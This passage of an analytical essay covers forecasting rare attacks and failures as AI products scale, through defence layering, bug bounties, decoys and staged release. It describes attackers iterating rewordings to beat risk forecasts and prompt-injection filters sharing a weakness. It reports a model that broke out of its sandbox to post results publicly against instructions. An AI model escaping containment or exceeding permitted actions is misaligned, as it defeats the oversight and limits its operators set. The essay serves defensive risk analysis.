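An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Forecasts of the worst query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so if both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Of all the worst-query forecasts, 34% were too low, which is dangerous because it understates the risk.

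The method did much better in a smaller and more realistic test, which counted any answer containing a key piece of information. Its forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. When no query in the sample worked more than half the time but one in the larger set did, the method predicted this 75% of the time. Another test involved no attackers and instead varied the instructions that businesses might give a model. Forecasts of how likely the model was to choose a harmful option were off by an average of five percentage points.

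None of these tests went beyond a thousandfold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue to billions of queries, but checking that would be too expensive.

### Where the queries come from

The method assumes that the sample and the deployment draw their queries from the same source. That is reasonable for many accidental failures, and a pilot is a good way to collect ordinary queries. OpenAI makes a similar assumption when it has a new model rewrite the last answer in recent conversations and counts the failures. But Jones and colleagues limited their misuse tests to attackers who don't adapt, and acknowledge that real attackers may adjust their queries to the model.

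In the invented example, only one query in 100,000 should work as often as once in 60 tries. But an attacker doesn't have to find one by chance. He can take the best of his first 1,000 queries, try a few dozen rewordings and keep whichever gets furthest. If one of them works once in 60 tries, repeating it 180 times gives him a 95% chance of success. That takes about 1,200 attempts in total, and the forecast for that many would have been wrong even if the line fitted perfectly.

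A follow-up, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), reports reliable forecasts for unseen queries. The test used 25 paraphrases of each of 309 original queries, 7,725 in total, with 30% as the sample and 70% as the deployment. If the split was random, nearly every "unseen" query had another paraphrase of the same original in the sample, which makes this an easier test than a new attacker would be. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still in its infancy.

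### Flaws seen only once

Jones and colleagues start with a list of behaviours to look for. The Good-Turing estimate instead predicts how often something of a kind not yet seen will appear. According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War.

Suppose someone has made n observations, and f₁ kinds appeared exactly once. If he sets one observation aside at random, it belongs to a kind missing from the rest only if it is one of those f₁. That happens with probability f₁/n, so the next observation should be of a new kind about as often:

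chance of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this to fuzzers, which look for software flaws by trying huge numbers of inputs. Each route that an input takes through the software counts as a kind, like a species in biology. Böhme ran a fuzzer on a widely used image library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 routes had appeared only once, which puts the chance that the next input takes a new route at 7 in a million. After 24 hours, the chance was below 1 in a million. The fuzzer had found no crashes, so any crash would count as a new kind, and the estimate is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input causes one.

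A related formula estimates how many routes remain undiscovered. It gave an estimated total of about 6,400 routes in the library after 12 hours of fuzzing and about 5,200 after 24. By the end of a week the fuzzer had found 5,392, so the first estimate was probably too high and the second was certainly too low.

A company could count attacks in the same way. If it has recorded 1,000 attacks of 40 kinds, and 12 of those kinds appeared only once, then about 1.2% of further attacks should be of a new kind. This estimate depends on how finely the company sorts attacks, since treating every rewording as a new kind will produce many more kinds that appear only once. A company that has recorded no attacks can't calculate the estimate.

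The estimate is for the next attack, and forecasts become less reliable as they reach further ahead. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) describes how the naturalist Alexander Corbet trapped butterflies in Malaya for two years, then asked how many new species he would catch in another two. The answer, 75, is the number of species he had caught once, minus the number caught twice, plus the number caught three times, and so on. This method works if the second trip is no longer than the first. Orlitsky and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, no method can reliably forecast beyond a certain multiple of the original sample size, and that this multiple grows with the logarithm of the number of observations. Collecting a thousand times as many observations therefore increases the multiple only a little.

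To go further, Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, assumes that the frequencies of rare kinds follow a power law. If S kinds have appeared so far and r is the number of future observations divided by past ones, his forecast of new kinds is

S × ((1 + r)^α − 1), with α = f₁ / S.

For the company with 40 kinds of attack and 12 singletons, α is 0.3, and a hundredfold increase in total attacks would produce about 119 new kinds. With 20 singletons instead of 12, α would be 0.5 and the forecast would be 360 new kinds. A difference of eight singletons among 1,000 attacks can therefore triple the forecast, even if the power law holds.

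### When the search learns

All these estimates assume that the chance of finding each kind stays the same. Many modern fuzzers break this assumption because they keep the inputs that reach new code and build on them. Ten minutes into the image library test, Böhme's fuzzer had reached 70.5% of the program's statements. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%.

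Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that standard estimates substantially understate residual risk, because a learning fuzzer becomes more likely to find a given error as it runs. They call this adaptive bias. An engineer who trusts the estimates may stop testing too early, when reaching the level of safety they indicate would take orders of magnitude more testing.

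Statisticians can correct some of this bias. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues split the record into short stretches, in which the fuzzer changes little, and follow the trend from one stretch to the next. Their error was at least ten times smaller than the older method's for four of five programs, and their forecasts reached up to three times the length of the original test. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) plan to test whether the bias fades late in a long run, though they note that it could also level off or grow again.

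The estimate can also be too high. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the hundredth run of a program enters a new region and touches about 1,000 pieces of code for the first time. Dividing the number of singletons (pieces of code seen in only one run) by the number of runs then gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. Counting the runs that contain a singleton instead gives 3 out of 100. A company has the same problem when one attacker uploads hundreds of near-copies of an attack, and counting attackers instead of attacks would help.

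A learning fuzzer is still much easier to predict than a criminal. It records everything it tries, and its rules don't change. Böhme points out that his estimates cover only inputs the fuzzer could produce. If a fuzzer only alters image files, running it longer won't show how likely a criminal is to email an employee a fake warning from the extension store.

### How layers of defence can keep up

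So far, more attempts have only made things worse for the company. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, gives a good reason to think that growth need not be ruinous. Suppose an attack has to get past n defences, each of which fails with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt gets through with probability pⁿ, and at least one of N attempts gets through with probability

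1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ.

Lohn considers very weak defences that each fail 43% of the time. With ten of them against five attacks, the chance of a breach is about 0.1%. Against 50,000 attacks, 21 defences keep the chance at about 0.1%. Eleven more defences offset a ten-thousandfold increase in attacks because each one cuts the number that get through by more than half.

When attacks increase k-fold, the number of extra defences needed is ln k / ln(1/p), where p is the probability that each defence fails. A ten-thousandfold increase therefore requires four extra defences if each fails 10% of the time, but 87 if each fails 90% of the time. Assuming the same p for every defence is cautious, because defences with different failure rates but the same average would together stop more attacks.

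These attackers never learn. Lohn also models one who finds a way past a defence and can then pass it every time. He needs about n(1 − p)/p failed attempts to defeat all the defences. For 21 defences with p at 43%, that is 28 attempts, whereas an attacker who starts afresh each time would need about 50 million. The layers now mainly give the company time to catch him. If he avoids detection with probability u on each attempt, and there are A such attackers, the chance that at least one gets through is

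1 − (1 − u^(n(1 − p)/p))ᴬ.

In Lohn's example, 100,000 attackers face 15 defences. Each defence fails 5% of the time, and the company detects 5% of attempts. The chance of a breach is about 4.4%. Doubling the defences to 30 reduces it to about 2 in 100 million.

Because of the same sensitivity, a breach becomes practically certain if the company detects 2.5% of attempts instead of 5%, with about 73 attackers expected to get through. A company that has seen few real attacks would find it hard to tell those two rates apart. The forecast also depends on attackers not sharing what they learn and on the company repairing every broken defence whenever it catches someone. The model may overstate the risk in one respect, because it leaves out the possibility that a repair prompted by one attacker also stops others.

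Lohn has been more pessimistic elsewhere. A summary of his December 2025 op-ed, CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), describes layered defence as breaking down against adaptive attackers at large scale. The two views are compatible, because the model's favourable result depends on defenders having enough truly separate layers and catching attackers while they learn.

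### Two defences with one weakness

Defences in the same product often share something, such as a language model, a supplier or a list of known attacks. Suppose an AI agent has two filters that each miss 1% of attacks. If they fail independently, 1 attack in 10,000 gets past both.

Now suppose both filters use the same language model, which can't read instructions written in a certain way, and 0.5% of attacks happen to be written that way. These get past both filters. To keep each filter's overall miss rate at 1%, let each miss about 0.5% of the remaining attacks independently. Both filters then miss

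0.005 + 0.995 × 0.005² ≈ 0.5% of attacks,

which is 50 times as many as before.

| Attempts | Chance of a breach, independent filters | Chance of a breach, shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 1% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 99% |

Testing each filter on its own would give the same 1% miss rate whether the filters were independent or shared a weakness. Testers would see the difference only by attacking the two together. A third filter with the same weakness would hardly help, because the combined miss rate can't fall below 0.5%. With three independent filters, it would fall to 1 in a million.

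Lohn's result does not hold if the defences share even a rare weakness. If 1 attack in 10,000 can bypass all 21 of his weak defences at once, 50,000 attacks will include about five such attacks, and the chance of a breach rises from 0.1% to 99%. To keep the added risk below 0.1%, the weakness would have to affect fewer than 1 attack in 50 million. These figures assume that attackers find the weakness by luck, but an attacker who understands it can use it in every attempt.

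Defences that work in different ways should share fewer weaknesses. A filter that reads web pages and a check that compares the agent's actions with the user's request would probably fail together less often than two filters built on the same model.

### More of the same, and something new

A company can extrapolate best when it expects more of the same kinds of attacks it has already seen. Suppose it records 2,000 attacks, of which four succeed, and expects 200,000 after the full release. If attackers keep using the same methods in the same proportions, about 400 will succeed. Because this estimate is based on only four successes, the 95% interval is wide, from about 110 to 1,020, but it is good enough for deciding how many people should handle complaints.

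Now suppose that 1% of the later attacks use a method nobody tried on the pilot, and that half of those succeed. The extra 1,000 successes bring the total to about 1,400, above the top of the interval. Recording ten times as many of the old attacks would narrow the interval around 400 and make the forecast look more trustworthy without bringing it closer to 1,400. The company might have used a Good-Turing estimate to predict that some new methods would appear, if they came from the same attackers as before, but not that half of the attacks using them would succeed.

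## How to make a pilot more informative

No formula can predict how well an untried attack will work, but a company can release its product in small steps and respond to what happens at each one, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* bases the case for this on the expected pace of AI progress. Experience with weaker systems would be of little use if very powerful AI arrived in a single jump. OpenAI expects a series of steadily more useful systems, so it thinks the way to make the next one safe is to "learn from the current system". It holds that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" because real use shows how people misuse a system, and gradual release gives everyone else time to adapt.

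OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case where this worked. The company had made a model trained to work alone for very long periods available for limited internal use. In one task, the model was told to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results publicly on GitHub. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this kind of behaviour. The company paused access, built new tests from the incidents, added a monitor that follows the model's work from start to finish, and then restored limited access.

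This is good evidence for gradual release, but the failures were accidental. The model was equally persistent with ten users or ten million, while a criminal's persistence depends on how much he can earn.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI had tried a staged release much earlier, with its language model GPT-2. It worried that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it published the smallest of four versions in February 2019 and the largest nine months later. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company looked for misuse in the meantime by monitoring forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. Staff saw some discussion of misusing GPT-2, but the people involved showed little technical understanding, and nobody seemed to be writing the necessary code.

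The lack of misuse of the smaller versions was one reason OpenAI felt confident enough to publish the larger ones. This was weak evidence, because the smaller versions wrote less well, which gave spammers less reason to build tools around them. Solaiman and colleagues also acknowledged that skilled groups, such as those working for governments, are hard to observe. OpenAI partly made up for this by having outside researchers study how terrorists might use the model and how easily its text could fool people.

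### Learning from attacks

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth et al., 2009) also gives a mathematical argument for waiting to see what attackers do. It models a system as a network of steps an attacker can take, such as breaking into a web server and then moving on to the database behind it. The defender divides a budget among the steps, and spending more on a step makes it more expensive to attack. In each round, the attacker sees the defences and chooses a route, and the defender then learns which route it was. The defender starts out knowing nothing and spending nothing, and after each attack shifts money towards the steps that attackers have used.

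The theorem compares this defender with one who knew the whole system in advance and chose the best fixed defence. Over T attacks, the attacker's average profit against the learner is higher by at most

B × √(ln E / 2T) + B × (ln E + h) / T,

where E is the number of steps and h depends on how easy they are to defend. With 100 steps and h = 1, the limits are as follows.

| Attacks | Extra profit per attack, at most | Total extra profit, at most |
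|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 × B | 7.1 × B |
| 100 | 0.21 × B | 21 × B |
| 10,000 | 0.016 × B | 157 × B |

The learner does almost as well as the planner in the long run, but this guarantee is of little use for the first few attacks. It describes the worst case, so the real gap may be much smaller.

Reacting to attacks can even be better than planning for them. Suppose a company has 100 databases that look equally important, but attackers want only one. A planner who doesn't know this will divide the budget equally, so the database the attackers want gets 1%. A defender who watches the attacks will soon learn which database to spend the money on.

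The result depends on the defender seeing every attack, being able to move money quickly, and surviving long enough to use what he learns. Barth and co-authors say that reacting is ill-suited to catastrophic attacks because there is no "next round". A cryptocurrency contract that loses its whole balance in the first attack is an example. The theorem also limits only what attackers earn, and victims may lose much more. A pilot with no attacks has no rounds, so a defender who followed the method exactly would finish it still spending nothing on defence.

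### What critics say about gradual release

Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later led policy research at OpenAI, disputes the company's claim that its caution over the model came from the old belief in a sudden jump. He said the release was itself incremental and had nothing to do with that belief (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He worried that OpenAI was setting a burden of proof under which people need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and "otherwise, just keep shipping". For attacks, such evidence may not exist until the product is large.

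Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and small changes between them. He doubted that new AI systems would always be so similar to the old ones. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, called iterative deployment "reckless experimenting on the public".

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, supports iterative deployment for now, but only if the company uses it partly "to figure out when to stop". He expects sudden changes at which existing precautions stop working. The attack threshold could produce such a change even if the product improved smoothly.

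Gradual release is therefore a reasonable way to handle failures that are visible, tolerable and reversible. To learn about other failures, a company has to change the pilot.

### Measuring the cost of an attack

Counting attacks is useful only if attackers turn up. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposes measuring the "cost to break" instead, which is the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a flaw. This is close to the fixed cost F in the attack threshold, although F also includes the cost of arranging to turn access into cash. The cost to break doesn't depend directly on the number of users, so a company can try to measure it while the product is still small.

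The company running the pilot offers a reward for every new flaw, fixes what people report, and continues until the reports stop. If nobody claims a $10,000 reward, breaking in presumably costs more than $10,000. If someone does claim it, breaking in costs at most $10,000, because a criminal could have bought the same flaw for that price.

To avoid paying too much for easy flaws, Schechter suggests starting with a low reward and raising it until someone claims it. Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, describes a version in which the company waits to release the product until the reward has gone unclaimed for some time. In his example, the reward starts at $100 and reaches $436 after 14 days without a report. (The text gives the increase as a dollar a day, but the sums use a dollar an hour.)

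Black-market prices for flaws are an ambiguous measure of security, because they depend on demand as well as on how hard the product is to break. A 2007 mailing-list post, *interesting paper on the economics of security*, says that flaws in Apple's Mac software were plentiful but worth almost nothing, because attackers were targeting Windows. When Apple released its Safari browser for Windows, someone found an exploitable flaw within two hours, although the same flaws had presumably been in the Mac version for years. A low price could therefore mean that a product is easy to break or that nobody wants to break it. A company that offers a reward creates a buyer even when criminals have no interest.

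### An unclaimed $10,000 reward

Suppose a company expects 10 million users after full release, each worth an average of 20 cents to an attacker, so a successful attack would bring in $2 million. During a pilot with 1,000 users, the company offers a $10,000 bounty for a way to carry out the attack, and nobody claims the bounty in 90 days.

If capable people looked hard, the attack probably costs more than $10,000. An attacker who earns 20 cents per user would then lose money on any product with fewer than 50,000 users. So the company has some reason to expand from 1,000 users to perhaps 50,000, even though no criminals appeared during the pilot.

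The unclaimed reward doesn't rule out attacks that cost between $10,000 and $2 million. A $50,000 attack would lose money for a bounty hunter but would net a criminal $1.95 million after the full release. To justify the full release this way, the company would need evidence that the attack costs about 200 times the reward.

Even the $10,000 limit may overstate how much work a tester will do. A tester who thinks he has a one-in-ten chance of being the first to find a flaw can expect to earn $1,000 on average, so he should stop after $1,000 worth of work. At the same odds, a criminal could justify spending up to $200,000 on an attack that would bring in $2 million.

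The number of people who looked also matters. Suppose the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the product has the kind of flaw it wants to find, and that each serious tester would have an independent 10% chance of finding it. If nobody claims the reward, the chances that the product has such a flaw are as follows.

| Serious testers | Chance that all miss an existing flaw | Remaining chance that there is a flaw |
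|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 81% | 45% |
| 20 | 12% | 11% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

An unclaimed reward for finding flaws is very weak evidence that a system has none if only two people tested it seriously. Fifty serious testers would make it strong evidence, though only about flaws that such testers could find.

The reward also covers only what its rules allow people to report. If they exclude tricking an employee or buying the developer's company, an unclaimed reward provides no evidence about either route. It also provides little evidence about attackers who already have suitable tools or don't care about money. The result goes out of date when the code changes or better AI tools make searching easier, so the company should keep the offer open.

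### Setting the reward by the final payoff

Ozment writes that an unclaimed reward shows a product to be safe only for information whose total value across all customers is no more than the reward. Schechter says in a footnote that a system that costs $1,000 to break can protect $100 only if the thief can't spread that cost over ten or more thefts. A scalable attack spreads the cost over millions of thefts.

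The reward doesn't have to match the $2 million an attack would bring in, because a criminal has other expenses. If he has to spend $1.2 million to reach victims and get the money out, a flaw is worth at most $800,000 to him. With a reward of $800,000, anyone who finds a flaw could earn as much by reporting it, without risking prison. But if testers found five such flaws, the company would have to pay $4 million, twice what the attack would bring in.

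A rising reward costs less, but if it rises too fast, testers have a reason to delay reporting flaws. If it doubles every two weeks, a tester who has found a flaw can expect to gain by waiting two weeks unless there is at least a 50% chance that someone else will report it in that time. If it rises by 5% every two weeks, waiting is worthwhile only if that chance is below about 5%. However, the reward would then take about three and a half years to go from $10,000 to $800,000, compared with about three months if it doubled every two weeks. A company that wants to pay less therefore has to wait longer for an answer.

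A reward that doubles every two weeks would reach that amount in about three months, so the company has to choose between getting an answer quickly and spending less.

Large rewards create other problems. An employee could plant a flaw and share the money with an outside tester, or testers could agree to wait for a higher price. Ozment suggests keeping the number of testers secret, so that no group can be sure that nobody else is searching. He also wants a trusted third party to hold the prize money and judge the reports, because people won't spend weeks on a search if they doubt that the company will pay.

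### Making sure that someone looks

*Decentralized Attack Search and the Design of Bug Bounty Schemes* models a contest in which people with different search costs decide whether to look for a flaw that may not exist, and only those with low enough costs take part. Even an unlimited crowd may miss the flaw unless some members enjoy searching enough to do it without a reward. Inviting more people can also lower the chance of finding it, presumably because each expects a smaller chance of winning. Adding paid experts can help, although fewer volunteers then take part.

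Skilled testers are also scarce. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* discusses a study of 61 programmes on HackerOne. The six most productive people sold an average of 27 flaws each over 23 months, but earned only about $16,500 a year from them. A company that wants several weeks of their time would do better to pay for it whether or not they find anything. Trail of Bits sells security audits, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the low earnings support it.

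Paid testers can also get advantages that an early attacker would lack, such as the source code, a description of the defences and permission to try thousands of attacks without being blocked. These save them some of the months an outsider would need to learn the product. If they still fail, the result is more reassuring than a failure by someone with little time and no such help, though an attacker with far more money could still succeed.

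The company can check how thoroughly testers are searching by planting flaws in their copy, where the flaws can't endanger users. Under the bounty model, planted flaws should attract more searchers by giving them a better chance of finding something. They also make an unclaimed reward easier to interpret, because if nobody finds a planted flaw that should take a few days to find, probably nobody has looked very hard.

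Planted flaws also give a rough estimate of how many real ones remain. If testers find five of ten planted flaws and eight real ones, the estimate is that they have found about half of the real flaws and about eight remain. With so few planted flaws, the number left could easily be anywhere from 2 to 35. The estimate also assumes that the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones, which is difficult to arrange.

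Companies may also choose testers who are unlikely to embarrass them. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral third party decide who gets early access to an AI model. This could reveal a wider range of uses, and testers would have less reason to fear losing access if they reported unflattering results.

### Decoys and limits on losses

A company can also make a pilot look more valuable to attackers than it is. The 1,000 users in the example are worth $200 to an attacker. If the company adds 200 decoy accounts that each seem to hold $5,000, and an attack succeeds on 1% of them, the expected revenue rises to $10,200. An attack with a fixed cost of $10,000 then appears worthwhile. Nobody has an honest reason to use a decoy account, so the company can treat any activity in one as a likely attack.

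Attackers have to notice the decoys and believe they are real. Convincing them is difficult with cryptocurrency because anyone can usually look up a wallet's balance. The company could put a real $10,000 in one wallet, as a bounty for attackers who would never report a flaw. But anyone the money attracts may also rob the real users, so the decoys should be in a separate copy of the product. Evidence on decoys in product pilots is hard to find, and their effect on attackers is largely a guess.

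Decoy agents could also browse the web without putting a user at risk. In the web archive discussed earlier, about one page in 120 million contained an attempt to extract secrets from an AI system. If a decoy agent can read a page for a tenth of a cent, finding one such page would cost about $120,000. Decoy email accounts might attract attacks more cheaply.

A cap on what each user can lose makes the first successful attack cheap enough for the company to learn from it, which brings the situation closer to the one in Barth's theorem. But a cap per user isn't enough against a scalable attack. With a cap of $100, an attack on 1% of 10 million users could still take $10 million, so the company also needs a limit on total losses, such as an automatic pause when payments to new recipients rise sharply.

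Caps also make a pilot less attractive to criminals, as Anthropic's ban on financial websites probably did. If a company raises the cap from $100 to $10,000 at launch, each victim may be worth 100 times as much. The company should treat that change like a hundredfold increase in users, and avoid raising the cap and adding many users at the same time.

### How long to hold each stage

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) explains that the time between release stages is for monitoring malicious activity and studying possible harms. There is no standard length, and substantial research can take weeks to years. To reveal attacks, a stage should last longer than attackers usually take to prepare, but the extra time helps only if the product is already worth attacking.

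Suppose attackers need 110 days to mount an attack and have no financial reason to try until a product has 250,000 users. A company that holds its product at 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million users for 110 days each will spend 440 days on the four stages, and for the first 330 it will have too few users to attract them. The company could instead spend only as long on the small stages as it needs to find accidental failures, then hold at 300,000 users for at least 110 days. An attack on 1% of users would then have 3,000 victims, compared with 100,000 after a full release to 10 million.

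The company won't know the threshold exactly, which is another reason to measure the cost of an attack first. An attacker may also wait for the hold to end, especially if the company has announced the date.

Failed attacks can be an early sign of interest, but a small pilot has too few of them to show a trend. At the earlier rate of one attack per million user-days, a tenfold increase would raise the expected number in a 90-day pilot with 1,000 users from 0.09 to only 0.9. The company therefore also has to look outside its own records, for example for people offering to buy access to accounts or sell tools for attacking the product. Forum discussions are less reliable. Solaiman and colleagues attributed much of the early talk about misusing GPT-2 to media attention, and the talk had declined within about three months.

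The company should decide in advance which signs would stop the expansion. Otherwise, it will have to decide while customers are waiting and the evidence is still ambiguous.

### Withdrawing the product

The faster a company can withdraw a product, the less harm a failed stage does. An attack that claims 5,000 victims a day would claim about 210 if stopped after one hour, and about 5,200 if stopped after 25 hours, the length of the Cyberhaven attack. The time needed to notice the attack counts too. A company can practise withdrawal during the pilot by switching the product off without warning the staff who would have to respond.

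Some releases can't be reversed. Mowshowitz thinks companies can release closed models more aggressively because they have better options if something goes wrong. But a closed model's weights, the numbers needed to run it elsewhere, can leak. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* reports that Stable Diffusion's weights leaked 12 days after Stability AI first offered the image generator through a hosted service.

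Leaked information is just as hard to take back. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post that its model had made without permission, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in the same competition cited it. That leak did little harm, but a company that leaked customers' passwords would still have to assume that someone had copied them, even if it closed the leak just as quickly.

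### What the guidance of 2026 asks for

Official guidance on AI agents recommends gradual expansion, but mostly for reasons other than attacker attention. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, advises organisations to start with low-risk tasks, increase an agent's access and independence in phases, and use continuous evaluation to decide when to expand and when to go back. The stated aim is to limit risk until operators and users understand the agent's limitations.

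IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and information technology, gives similar advice in its January 2026 framework for AI agents. Organisations can limit which users, tools or systems a rollout includes, for example by starting with trained users and lower-risk internal systems. This should reduce accidents, but it keeps the agent away from many of the people and places an attacker would use.

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, recommends restricting what agents can do and notes that the potential damage grows with the permissions users grant. One restriction it discusses is preventing an agent from having access to private data, untrusted content and external communication all at once. It doesn't set out a procedure for staged release, and it says that many agent security problems still lack standard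 tests.

None of the three makes expansion depend on what an attacker could earn. The Australian Signals Directorate comes closest, since it asks organisations to keep comparing their agents with evolving threat models, and a good threat model would include attackers' motives. But a company could follow its advice on phased deployment, see no incidents among 1,000 users and expand to 10 million without estimating how much more an attack would then be worth.
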